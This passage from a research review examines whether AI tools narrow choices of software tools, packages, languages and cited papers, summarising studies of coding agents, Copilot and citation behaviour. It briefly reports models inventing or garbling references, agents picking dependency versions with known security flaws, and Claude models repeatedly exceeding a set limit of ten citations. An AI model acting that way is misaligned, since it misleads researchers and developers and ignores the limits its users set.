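In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.3, the same questions about 12 kinds of tool in five projects. The two agents had the same most common choice for seven of the 12. Six of those shared choices were custom code rather than an existing product, and the seventh was Grafana, which developers use to search records of what a program has done.

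Two of the largest differences between Claude Code and Codex involved products that the AI companies own. Claude Code chose Anthropic's Bun in 63% of its answers about how to run JavaScript, and Codex chose it in 13%. Codex chose OpenAI's Statsig in 27% of its answers about switching features on and off, and Claude Code never did. Ong points out that the pattern doesn't prove deliberate steering, since the training data and documentation could produce it too. Without a neutral agent of the kind Catal and colleagues used, the comparison also can't show whether Claude Code chose Bun unusually often or Codex chose it unusually rarely, and each agent gave only 30 answers.

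This disagreement slightly eases the concern about monoculture. The three Claude models in the February audit agreed on the leading tool for 18 of 20 jobs within each programming language. That audit covered different jobs, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that developers are more likely to get the same tools if their agents come from the same company.

### Old favourites and recent challengers

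These defaults only partly keep old tools in place. They include PostgreSQL, Stripe and pytest, the usual tool for testing Python programs, which are all old and dominant. But Claude Code also favored some products over better-known ones: Zustand over Redux, Vitest over Jest for testing JavaScript, and Resend over SendGrid for sending email. Redux and Jest should have won easily if the choice depended only on how much text had accumulated about each tool.

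Some defaults also changed quickly. The table shows how often each model chose Drizzle, a newer JavaScript database library, over the older Prisma, and how often it wrote custom code across all kinds of tools.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | August 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Drizzle | 21% | 60% | 100% | 93% |
| Custom code | 11% | 12% | 14% | 21% |

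Most of Drizzle's rise took place among the first three models, which have the same training cutoff according to the dates Amplifying published in July. Later data therefore can't explain that change, although the mix of data may have differed. In February, Ong and Vikati had described the rise as a sign that newer training data leads to newer tools. The Drizzle figures rest on only 14 or 15 answers per model, but a move from 3 out of 14 to 15 out of 15 is too large to be chance.

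Preference tuning is a plausible cause. In Parikh's brand tests, it strengthened the models' tendency to recommend smaller specialist brands over market leaders. The choice of Zustand over Redux looks similar, but it could also reflect good judgment, because many experienced developers had come to find Redux needlessly complicated. The choices don't always shift towards newer tools. In the Python project, the most frequently chosen database library went from SQLModel in February to the much older SQLAlchemy with Fable 5.

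The evidence for entrenchment in software is mixed. Models from 2024 favoured established Python libraries over faster-growing ones. The 2026 agents have strengthened a few leading tools, such as Stripe, and stopped choosing others. Prisma's makers have more reason to worry about sudden changes than about old defaults, because Opus 4.5 chose their library in 40% of its answers and its successor never did. Tools usually lose human users gradually, as one team after another switches, but a tool that agents stop choosing could disappear from most new projects soon after a model's release, and perhaps return with the next one.

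### What a model can use and what it proposes

The programmer Simon Willison had expected coding agents to push developers towards well-established tools. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* (March 2026), he reported that this had not happened to him. He was getting excellent results with tools he had only just written, which no model could have seen in training, by telling the agent to read their help pages first. Agents also coped with private code by studying the existing examples, trying something, testing it and correcting their mistakes.

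This is one skilled developer's experience rather than a measurement, but it weakens the case for a lasting productivity loss. Gu and colleagues used older models, named the framework in their prompts, and supplied no documentation. Repeating their experiment with current agents, with and without the documentation, would show how much of the loss remains. The rarest languages would be the most interesting to test, because a help page can explain a small tool much more easily than a whole language.

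Willison separates his point from the question of which tools models recommend, for which he cites Ong and Vikati's audit. He lists Prisma among the projects that had published official instructions to help agents use their tools. Four months later, Fable 5 chose Prisma once in 14 answers about database libraries for JavaScript. Good instructions help an agent use a tool it has already chosen, but they may do little to make agents choose it.

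In established projects, developers have often already chosen the libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to public projects. The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries, far more than the few dozen in the earlier tests, but only 1.3% of the proposals added a library that the project didn't already have. Much of the variety therefore came from the developers' earlier choices.

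A model's defaults matter most when someone starts a project without saying which tools to use. Experienced developers can name an unusual library and have the agent read its manual. Beginners may not know they have a choice, and the makers of a new library can't reach them through an agent that never mentions it.

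## GitHub Copilot: did AI suggestions change which software people build on?

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a developer types. The preview GitHub released in June 2021 could finish a line or write a short function, but it couldn't open a second file or run a program. A developer who typed "import" might see the name of a package (a library published in a public catalogue) and accept it with one key. This is a much smaller intervention than an agent installing a database. But Copilot supported only some programming languages, so researchers can compare those with the others to test whether its suggestions changed what people used.

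### Python compared with R

Batikas (2026), in *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*, compared Python, which Copilot fully supported, with R, a language for statistics that it did not fully support. His starting date was October 2021, when GitHub opened Copilot to users of two more families of code editor. The number of people with access rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000 within a month. He followed 1,351 packages, all available in both languages, for 36 months. He studied the packages individually and each language as a whole market.

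The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in R after October 2021 from the change in Python over the same period. The remainder is Copilot's effect if the two languages would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Many Python programmers didn't use Copilot and a few R programmers did, so the result is the effect of making Copilot available, which was probably smaller than the effect on the people who used it.

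Batikas measured concentration by counting dependents. One package is a dependent of another if its manifest, the file that lists what it needs to run, names the other package. Relative to R, Python's concentration index rose by 1.90 ten-thousandths and its entropy fell by 0.030. The effective number of packages is the exponential of entropy, and it started at 961:

entropy before = ln 961 ≈ 6.868

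entropy after = 6.868 − 0.030 = 6.838

effective number after = e^6.838 ≈ 933

That is about 28 fewer effective packages, or 3%. Dependents became slightly more concentrated on the leading packages, as if a market of 961 equally popular packages had shrunk to 933, but this doesn't mean that 28 packages disappeared.

### Whether 3% is a lot

The rise in concentration is tiny by the standards of competition policy. Antitrust agencies multiply the concentration index by 10,000, which makes this a rise of 1.9 points, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines a rise is significant if it exceeds 100 points. Those guidelines were written for industries with a handful of firms, so the 3% loss of variety is a more useful figure here. A single loss of that size would hardly matter, but repeated every year it would remove about a quarter of the variety in ten years. The 36 months of data can't show whether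 the loss is a single event or will continue each year.

The result passed two checks. Batikas repeated the analysis as if Copilot's access had widened in October 2020, a year before it did, and found no effect on any of four measures of concentration, so concentration in Python and R was not already diverging. He also compared Rust with Haskell and found a larger effect in the same direction. The index rose by 3.39 ten-thousandths and entropy fell by 0.055, a loss of about 5% of the effective number.

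But each of these market comparisons involves only two languages, so anything else that affected Python and not R after October 2021 would look like an effect of Copilot. The machine learning boom is an obvious candidate, because it happened mostly in Python and many of the new projects build on the same few packages. The 2020 check can't rule out something that began later. The comparison of Rust and Haskell helps, since neither is a main language for machine learning, but Rust was also attracting many new programmers in those years. 100,000 people were also a small fraction of Python's users, so if Copilot did cause the change, most of it probably came after June 2022, when GitHub made Copilot generally available.

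### Trying a package and depending on it

Package-level results show where the concentration came from. Batikas divided the packages into quarters by how many dependents they had before Copilot. A fork is a copy of a project's code that a developer makes to study or change it.

| Packages | Forks | Downloads | New dependents per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest dependents | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
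| Second quarter | No clear change | +8.7% | No clear change |
| Third quarter | +2.8% | +29.0% | No clear change |
| Most dependents | +5.4% | +8.8% | +0.219 |
| All packages | +2.6% | +10.3% | No clear change |

Forks and downloads rose fairly broadly, though not for the least used packages. New dependents rose only for packages that already had the most dependents. Batikas attributes the difference to how much commitment each step takes. Trying a package takes little effort, so developers try more of them when AI makes packages easier to find and use. Listing a package in a manifest ties a project to it, so developers fall back on what seems safe, which is also what Copilot tends to suggest.

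Even the top packages gained little, about one extra dependent each every four or five months. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people chose a package, because automated systems often reinstall a program's packages every time they test it.

*The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) also compared Python with R, using 1,187 packages in each. Contributions to the Python packages rose after Copilot's release, with a larger increase in work refining existing features than in work adding new ones. Contributions are a different outcome from the choice of dependencies, but the result fits the idea that autocomplete helps most with what already exists.

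### Why Copilot is a plausible cause

To examine the mechanism, Batikas had models like Copilot's complete real import statements. The models favoured packages in the top quarter by a factor of 2.33. They had the same preference in R, but the leading packages gained dependents only in Python, where Copilot was available. If these packages had gained only because popular packages attract more users, one would expect the R versions to have gained too.

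The models' completions predicted a package's gains, but how often it appeared in the raw training data did not. This agrees with Parikh's census of one-word answers. The makers of a new package would therefore have to prompt the models to work out its prospects, because they could not easily do so by counting how often people mention it.

The test is weaker if those models' training data ran past October 2021, because their preferences would then partly reflect the gains they are supposed to predict.

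Batikas did not measure the quality of the packages. The ones with the most dependents may well be the best tested and the most likely to have their bugs fixed, in which case suggesting them to beginners is good advice. His results are evidence of slight narrowing, but they don't show that any package kept its lead longer than its quality justified.

### The same developers, trying more libraries

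Research on individual developers seems to show the opposite. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of each developer's code AI had written, then checked whether the developer's choice of libraries changed.

They first needed a way to recognise AI-written code. They collected Python functions (short, self-contained blocks of code), mostly from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. They then trained a classifier on the resulting pairs, in which a person and an AI had written functions that did much the same job. Given one human-written and one AI-written function it had not seen before, the classifier would rate the AI's as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

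The study covered 5 million functions from more than 30 million commits (saved changes to a project) by 160,097 developers in six countries between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of American developers' Python functions.

Daniotti and colleagues then compared each American developer's work across quarters, adjusting for trends that affected everyone. Developers who went from having AI write none of their code to 29% of it made 3.6% more commits, with a similar rise in commits that added new libraries, and used 2.7% more new combinations of libraries. Almost all the gains went to experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, even though the newest GitHub users had AI write 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced. Similarly, the stronger Kenyan business owners made more unusual changes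 than the weaker ones after getting the same advice.

Comparing developers with themselves rules out the explanation that adventurous people use more AI, but not the explanation that people use more AI when they start something unfamiliar, which would bring in new libraries anyway. On the other hand, the classifier's mistakes probably make the estimates too low.

### How individuals can explore while the market narrows

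Suppose nine developers each build on one specialist library that none of the others use. The effective number of libraries is nine. An AI assistant then introduces all nine to pandas, and they use it alongside their own library. Each developer now uses two libraries, and the total in use has risen from nine to ten. But pandas accounts for half of all use, so the effective number has fallen to six by the entropy formula.

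Nobody in this example gave anything up, and all nine may be better off. So a modest fall in the effective number isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful if the specialist libraries lose the users or contributors they need to survive, or if pandas has a flaw that now affects everyone.

One of Daniotti and colleagues' checks fits this account. They repeated the analysis with only the 5,000 most common libraries, to rule out obscure, low-quality ones as the cause of their result, and the findings hardly changed. Much of the exploration therefore took place among well-known libraries, although 5,000 libraries still leave plenty of room for variety. Their 2025 preprint also concluded that AI leads to combinations that nobody had used before, but the published article leaves that conclusion out. If developers are mostly adopting combinations that are new to them but familiar to others,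 their individual exploration is weak evidence about variety across the profession.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap between making software and using it. After AI coding tools spread, moderately more new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use did not increase.

AI might also have concentrated success among fewer of the people who write packages. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, followed contributors from 2015 to 2025 and measured each person's work by how many packages came to depend on it. They estimated how much of a contributor's repeated success came from a lasting personal advantage, such as skill or reputation. After allowing for how careers change with age, they found that the weight of this advantage shifted by 0.03 following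 ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.23. This is not a detectable change, but the interval is wide enough that a substantial increase or decrease remains possible. The ranking of packages could also have changed even if the ranking of people stayed stable.

### More users, less income

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how a package might gain users but lose the income that pays for its maintenance. Vibe coding means having an AI agent build software with little or no manual coding, often without learning which packages the agent used.

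In the model, a developer writes a package before knowing how good it will be, then publishes it if the reward from its users outweighs the work of documenting and maintaining it. The reward may be reputation, consulting work or sales of a paid version. It comes from people who read the documentation, report bugs and notice what else the developer offers. AI encourages developers by making new software easier to write. But a user whose agent handles the package never visits its website, so the developer gains less from each user.

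Koren and colleagues first consider a short run in which AI lowers the cost of development but users still deal with packages directly. More developers start projects, and the average quality of published packages rises. In the long run, users switch to agents too. If 70% of use goes through agents and those users bring the developer nothing, the reward per user falls by 70%, and so does the number of published packages. With Koren and colleagues' preferred parameter values, average quality falls by about 5%, and users end up more than a third worse off, even after counting the convenience of the agents. Cheaper development doesn't prevent these losses, because it could offset a fall in reward of only about 11%.

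The size of the collapse follows almost directly from the assumption that users who rely on agents contribute nothing. Many maintainers have other support. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organisations put $7.7 billion a year into open-source software, mostly as their employees' time. An employer that needs a package has a reason to maintain it whether people or agents read its documentation. Koren and colleagues calculate that at least 84% of income would have to come from such sources to keep as many developers starting projects as before, and they think many parts of open source fall well short of that.

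Their most striking example is Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages. Its weekly downloads have risen steadily, while questions about it on the help site Stack Overflow have declined. Its creator, Adam Wathan, reported in January 2026 that visits to the documentation were down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%. This fits the model's prediction, but Tailwind is only one company and may have had other troubles. For example, it sells ready-made designs, and shadcn/ui, which Claude Code often chooses, offers similar designs for free that are also styled with Tailwind. Some customers may have switched to a free alternative that their agent installed.

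Tailwind also shows that a tool can become the default without prospering. The packages that gained dependents in Batikas's study could be in the same position, with more projects relying on them but fewer people paying for or contributing to their upkeep.

### Did AI make TypeScript number one?

In August 2025 TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub, passing Python and JavaScript. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what kind of data each variable holds. In GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, Andrea Griffiths attributes the change to "convenience loops", in which models write more reliable code in TypeScript because type declarations rule out many mistakes, and developers return to it because they had less trouble with it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Idan Gazit, who leads the GitHub team behind Copilot,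 has a similar view. He thinks that when choosing a language, developers now consider how much a model will help them use it, as well as the language's speed, its libraries and how well they know it.

The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is only a correlation. TypeScript led Python by about 42,000 contributors out of 2.63 million, according to Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025*. TypeScript had gained over a million contributors in a year, or 66%. Python, which doesn't require type declarations, gained about 850,000, or 49%, according to GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*. Many web frameworks now set up new projects in TypeScript by default, which would have raised its numbers even without AI. GitHub sells Copilot, so it has an interest in people believing that AI decides which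 languages succeed.

Even if AI caused the change, it would be poor evidence of entrenchment, because the languages that lost the lead were older and had far more accumulated text. A preference for languages that models handle well could still narrow the range of languages in use over time, but it would favour languages with features that help the models, and those are not always the most popular languages.

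### From autocomplete to agents

The Copilot evidence already describes an old way of working. Agents started more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Batikas calls his estimate a lower bound for this reason. An agent can write the manifest itself, while autocomplete still leaves a person to decide what goes into it.

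That argument is persuasive if agents pick the same tools as autocomplete and fewer people check their choices. But agents don't always pick the leading tool, as Claude Code's choice of Zustand over Redux showed. They also write a lot of custom code, which Batikas's measures would miss because it adds no dependents to any package.

Agents also seldom add dependencies to existing projects. Twist and Zhang found that agents added dependencies in 6.1% of C# pull requests, 2.8% of Python ones and 0.1% of TypeScript ones. The 2,128 additions included 1,119 different packages. Much of this variety came from a few pull requests that created entire projects, so new projects are the best place to look for an effect on the market.

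When agents do change dependencies, they may make worse choices than people. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examines 117,062 dependency changes made by agents and humans. The agents chose versions with known security flaws 2.46% of the time, and their changes made security worse overall, while the human changes improved it. The study is preliminary, and newer agents may do better. But if many projects use the same agent, they could share its bad version choices even when they depend on different packages.

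Agents may also broaden what one person can do more than autocomplete did. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 GitHub users who adopted Claude Code. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. About two thirds of the increase remained when they left out commits that listed Claude as a co-author. They don't claim that Claude Code caused the increase, because someone who decides to write an app in Rust may install an agent for that purpose. As in the pandas example, thousands of developers could each add languages while the profession as a whole moves towards the same few.

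In the Copilot studies, suggestions that developers could ignore seem to have slightly shifted some of their more lasting choices towards packages that were already leading. The studies don't show how large the shift will be when an agent makes the choice, or whether it will favour the same packages.

Such a study would be harder to do now. Popular agents work in almost every common language, so no equivalent of R remains for comparison. Researchers could instead count a developer's dependencies before and after they first use an agent, as Quispe and Xu did with languages. But on October 8, 2025, GitHub removed the information about who wrote each commit from its public event stream, and Ibrahim and Zaki report that no public source can replace it for later dates. The package catalogues will still show whether dependents are becoming more concentrated, but researchers outside GitHub will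 struggle to link any change to particular developers' use of AI.

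## Scientific literature: which papers models tell researchers to read and cite

Scientific papers list the work they build on, and databases have collected these lists for decades. If language models steer researchers towards the same papers, the effect should eventually appear in the lists. This matters to authors because hiring and funding committees look at citations, and to readers because they often find older work by following references. So far the evidence conflicts. In most tests, models favour papers that are already famous, but the largest study of researchers found that those who started using AI cited newer and slightly less famous work.

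### References from memory

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) warned that models could amplify the Matthew effect, in which highly cited papers attract still more citations. *LLMs Amplify Matthew Effect* (2025), a talk from the same research group, reports that the bias towards highly cited papers remained after a control for selection bias. The models' references also skewed towards recent publications, small teams of authors and short titles. For a larger study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), the group gave a model the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of a published paper and asked for a set number of relevant references.

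*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) indicates the size of the bias. The real papers among the references supplied by ten models had a median of between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with between 50 and 100 for all papers in the four fields.

That comparison exaggerates the models' bias, because people also cite famous papers more than obscure ones. Suppose a field has ten papers, one with 91 citations and nine with one citation each. The median paper has one citation, but 91 of the field's 100 citations go to the famous paper. Someone who cited papers in the same proportions would look heavily biased if the papers they cited were compared with the median paper. It is fairer to compare the models' citations with those of human authors in the same situation.

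### Filling in a missing citation

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used that baseline. They took 1,746 papers from three leading conferences on language processing in 2025 and removed one citing sentence at a time. They gave each of six models the paper's title, venue and year, the section heading, the sentences before and after the gap, and the number of works to cite. Each model had to name that many real papers and write the missing sentence. The papers contained about 64,000 citing sentences, with 133,000 citations.

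A separate model then labelled every sentence, whether written by a human or an AI, without seeing the titles of the cited papers. A citation is supporting if the cited work backs the author's claims or methods, contrasting if it is a rival approach or a finding the author disputes, and mentioning if it is only background.

| | Human authors | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 21% | 20–41% |
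| Contrasting citations | 19% | 11–17% |
| Citations of the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators | 7–10% | 0.5–1.6% |

When the models cited work to support a claim, they chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people chose. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, and two models picked less popular papers than people did. But the papers they cited for contrast were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose.

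Some of that age gap was unavoidable. The conference papers appeared after the models' training cutoffs and the models worked from memory, so they couldn't name the newest rival work that the human authors were criticising. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with only cited works from before 2024, the age gap was still larger for contrasting citations than for the others, but only by 0.4 to 1.0 years.

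Training cutoffs may also help explain why Algaba's group found a preference for recent papers. The papers in their larger study dated from 1999 to 2021, so the models had probably been trained on plenty of newer work on the same subjects. The tasks also differed, with one study asking for a whole reference list and the other for one sentence. Neither result shows that models generally favor old or new papers.

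The lack of criticism is harder to explain away. In one gap, the human authors objected that language models fail to apply an understanding of other people's minds when making decisions. GPT-5.1 instead wrote that such an understanding can emerge in large models, and cited a different paper. Across the six models, only 35 to 51% of contrasting sentences stayed contrasting, and 12 to 31% became supporting. Three human annotators saw the same shift in a sample of 90 sentences, so it isn't just an artifact of the model that did the labelling.

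Still, a person who saw only the two neighbouring sentences might also have missed that the author was about to disagree, and the study did not test people this way. But GPT-5.1 did little better with more information. In a sample where a third of the human citations were contrasting, about 10% of GPT-5.1's were, and that share hardly changed when it received the whole paragraph and the abstract, or when it could search the web.

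The models' suggestions were less tied to the authors' social circles for a simpler reason. Nobody told the models who had written the paper, so they could hardly have favoured the authors' colleagues. A chatbot often has as little information about the researcher using it, so it may well introduce her to work by people she doesn't know. It is less clear whether this improves her paper, since researchers sometimes cite their own earlier work because the new work continues it.

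All these results cover only references that Liu and colleagues could find in a database of publications. Depending on the model, 18 to 61% of references were missing from the database, compared with 13% of the human ones. In an audit of two models, most of the missing references were invented or had garbled titles. The references that Liu and colleagues did find are to papers the models named correctly, which are likely to be the famous ones.

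### Choosing ten papers from thirty

Memory matters less if a tool first searches a database and gives the model a list of real papers, but the model still has to choose among them. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that choice by itself in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* They looked for citation monoculture, in which different models select the same narrow set of papers even though no single citation is wrong.

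They used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded obscure papers and classics. For each of 120 requests, they drew 30 of the papers at random and asked the model to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them. They showed the model the real titles and abstracts, but invented the authors' surnames, randomized the years, and hid the venues and citation counts. They needed the limit of ten because, in trials without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable preference.

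Some papers would be cited more than others even if a model chose at random. Each paper appeared on about 30 lists, so a model picking ten papers at random from each list would cite each paper about ten times on average, but by chance some would get 15 citations and others five. To measure this effect, Alemohammad and colleagues replayed every request 150 times with the same list and number of citations, but picked the papers at random. In these replays, the twelve most cited papers, a tenth of the total, received an average of 15.6% of the citations.

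When the models chose, the top twelve papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations. The table gives results for seven of the eleven models. The effective number of papers, calculated here as 1/HHI, would be 120 if every paper received the same number of citations.

| Model | Share of the top twelve | Effective number of papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 68 | 15 |
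| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 64 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 64 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 64 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 70 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 79 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 83 | 2 |
| Random choice | 15.6% | 110 | 0 |

The average paper appeared on only 30 lists, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the twelve papers it chose most about 30 times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cited 20 of the papers. The smallest and oldest models came closest to choosing at random, but among the others, the concentration of citations didn't rise steadily with ability. For example, GPT-5 mini's citations were slightly more concentrated than GPT-5's.

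### One ranking for eleven models

To compare the models' tastes, Alemohammad and colleagues drew up a preference map for each one, consisting of scores for 120 papers. A paper's score is the share of its appearances in which the model cited it, minus the roughly 33% expected from random choice. A paper cited on 24 of 30 lists scores +47 percentage points, and one cited on three of 30 scores −23. Each model's map was very stable, since two random halves of the requests produced nearly the same scores.

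The maps of different models were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. One shared ranking explained 68 to 73% of the variation across the eleven models. Models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company, so consulting several vendors would only partly widen the selection.

The models also agreed on individual papers far more often than chance would predict. Of the papers on offer, 2.5% were cited by all eleven models and 19% by none. If the models had chosen independently at the same overall rate, those shares would have been about 0.0005% and 1%.

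However, independent choice is a demanding baseline, as Jo and colleagues showed with test questions of unequal difficulty. If some papers are more useful for the task, competent readers will tend to pick the same ones.

### What the experts' choices can show

Alemohammad and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving the task to eight researchers who knew the field. Together they completed 53 of the 120 requests, choosing papers without writing anything. Their twelve most cited papers received 18.9% of the citations, compared with 18.7% if they had chosen at random from the same lists. The random figure is higher than before because chance has a larger effect with fewer requests. On the same 53 requests, the models' shares ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%, and they stayed well above random when the models, like the researchers, only had to list papers.

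At face value, this means that readers who know the field don't see the difference in merit that the models' shared ranking implies. But one person completed 41 of the 53 requests, so the result is weak evidence on whether experts' differing tastes balance out. That person's choices looked random even when analysed alone. Experts who chose a paper from one list were also no more likely to choose it from another.

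People with firm views about which papers matter should have shown some consistency. These papers may be about equally worth citing, since all were moderately successful, or the experts may have built a different argument from each list. Eight people clicking through the lists without much thought would also have produced these figures.

Random choice is also a strange standard for a literature review, because a program that picked ten papers at random would match the baseline perfectly and still write a poor review. Comparing the models with this baseline can show that they share a stable preference, but not that the preference is a bad one.

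The experts' choices overlapped with the models' only as often as chance would predict. This counts against the idea that the shared ranking measures quality only if the experts judged carefully, because experts picking more or less at random would have overlapped just as little with a perfect ranking. A better test would give the same lists to a dozen experts and check whether they agree with each other before comparing their choices with the models'.

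Another problem is that scientists usually see famous names and citation counts when they choose papers, and their citations are concentrated on a small share of them. Models that recommend a narrower range of papers than these eight experts might still recommend a broader range than scientists cite in published work.

### Quality, relevance or reputation

The shared ranking depended mostly on what the papers were about. The models favoured core methods and theory over applications. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" ranked near the top, while a paper on detecting objects in 3D ranked low. Relevance may partly explain this, because every request gave the topic as knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning, and a paper on methods is more useful for a general review of that topic than one on 3D object detection. The experts had the same preference, but it was much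 weaker.

The ranking could also reflect reputation, since the models were probably trained on these papers and on signs of how other scientists regarded them. Alemohammad and colleagues therefore had the models reword all the titles and abstracts, then repeated the test with GPT-5 mini. Its preferences barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.96 for the four rewrites that best kept the meaning while changing the wording. So the model wasn't matching memorised phrases, though it might still have recognised a well-known idea. The researchers leave open whether models have absorbed the existing consensus or share a judgment of what a citable paper looks like.

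In a later part of the experiment, eight models from OpenAI and Google wrote papers over twelve rounds, and each round's papers joined the pool for the next. The researchers left out the Claude models because they repeatedly exceeded the limit of ten citations. By the last round the pool held 1,440 papers, only 120 of them real. Each model still cited some AI-written papers more often than others, but these were mostly different papers for each model. The correlation between the models' citation rates was 0.20 for the AI-written papers, compared with 0.68 for the real ones.

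If the models shared a general sense of quality, it should carry over to new papers. The drop in agreement therefore suggests that their earlier agreement came from the papers' reputations, but this evidence is not conclusive. The AI-written papers were all reviews and position pieces on one topic, so they probably varied much less in their balance between methods and applications, which accounted for much of the models' agreement.

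The same rounds show the effect of a fixed preference as AI-written text fills a field. In the first round, the models cited a real paper 33% of the times it appeared on a list. By the last round, they did so 63% of the time on average, and one model did so 92% of the time. One reason is that a real paper faced fewer strong rivals as the pool filled up. Within a single round, the same real paper did better on lists with fewer other real papers. But real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%, because a typical list now had only two or three of them.

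In the experiment, citing a paper never made it more likely to appear on later lists. Many search tools rank papers partly by their citations, so the experiment leaves out a kind of feedback that might matter a great deal in practice.

Real tools also show the information that this experiment removed. Even the invented surnames had a small effect on GPT-5 mini's choices, though they carried no information about the papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) gave four models reference lists with invented male or female authors. GPT-4o favoured papers with male authors when one gender outnumbered the other, but no model showed a gender bias when the numbers were equal. Names, venues and citation counts could therefore add to the concentration that comes from titles and abstracts.

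### What researchers cited after adopting AI

None of these experiments followed a researcher writing a paper. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer, using 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, often before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover physics, mathematics, computing, biology and the social sciences. The researchers left out arXiv papers in the main branches of AI so that the boom in AI research would not distort the results.

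They identified AI use from the words in each abstract. They counted how often each word appeared in abstracts written before ChatGPT, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and counted again. From these counts and the words in a later abstract, they estimated what fraction of its sentences AI had modified. If the estimate exceeded 10%, they classed the paper as AI-assisted and counted its authors as adopters from then on. They compared the adopters' references before and after that date with those of authors who had no AI-assisted papers.

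After adoption, authors cited books 11.9% more often, though the increase was not statistically significant on SSRN. The works they cited were also 0.38 years newer and had 2.3% fewer citations.

Kusumegi and colleagues also ran a second analysis that didn't depend on detecting AI text. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. They used arXiv's records to compare what visitors from Bing and from Google read before and after the launch. Relative to Google's users, Bing's users opened 26.3% more books, and the papers they opened were about two months newer and less cited. This is better evidence of cause and effect, because Microsoft chose when to launch the chatbot, whereas researchers decide for themselves when to start writing with AI.

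Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that AI directs scholars to a more diverse body of knowledge. The result for books supports this, but the result for citation counts is less convincing. The researchers counted the citations each reference had received by July 2024, and newer papers have had less time to be cited. For a paper that is eight years old, being 0.38 years younger means about 5% less time to collect citations, which could by itself explain a 2.3% drop.

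Adopters may also have changed in other ways. They posted 36% more papers on arXiv than the comparison group, and some may have moved into new subjects where the literature is more recent. The paper's authors acknowledge that the assumptions needed to show cause and effect are hard to satisfy. Their data also predate reasoning models and the research agents that search and write at length.

### How both findings can hold

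A shift towards newer, less famous papers doesn't rule out monoculture. Suppose ten researchers each cite a different 2005 paper with 1,000 citations. Then they all start using the same AI search tool, and it leads them to replace those papers with a single 2023 paper that has 50 citations. Their references are now newer and less famous, but together they cite one paper instead of ten. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the age and popularity of what authors cited, not how much different authors' references overlapped. Someone could also use their reference lists to measure overlap, by comparing how concentrated citations are among adopters as a group and among non-adopters as a group.

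The studies also tested different ways of finding papers. Liu and colleagues mostly asked models to recall references, which favours papers that many other texts discuss and excludes anything after the training cutoff. Bing's chatbot could search, so it could find last month's preprint or a chapter in an old textbook. The preference for famous papers may therefore weaken as more tools search by default. Search would not weaken the shared ranking in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment, because that ranking appeared when the models had already been given real papers.

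Many of the adopters may not have let AI choose their references. The detector identifies AI wording in abstracts, and a researcher who asks a chatbot to polish her English could still have found every reference herself. Even if she asked it for suggestions, she would have skipped any she thought irrelevant and added recent papers she had heard about at conferences. That human contribution was probably large before June 2024. It will be smaller if she asks an agent to search, choose ten papers and draft the review, and then checks only that the papers exist.

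## Research questions and experiments: does AI narrow what scientists try?

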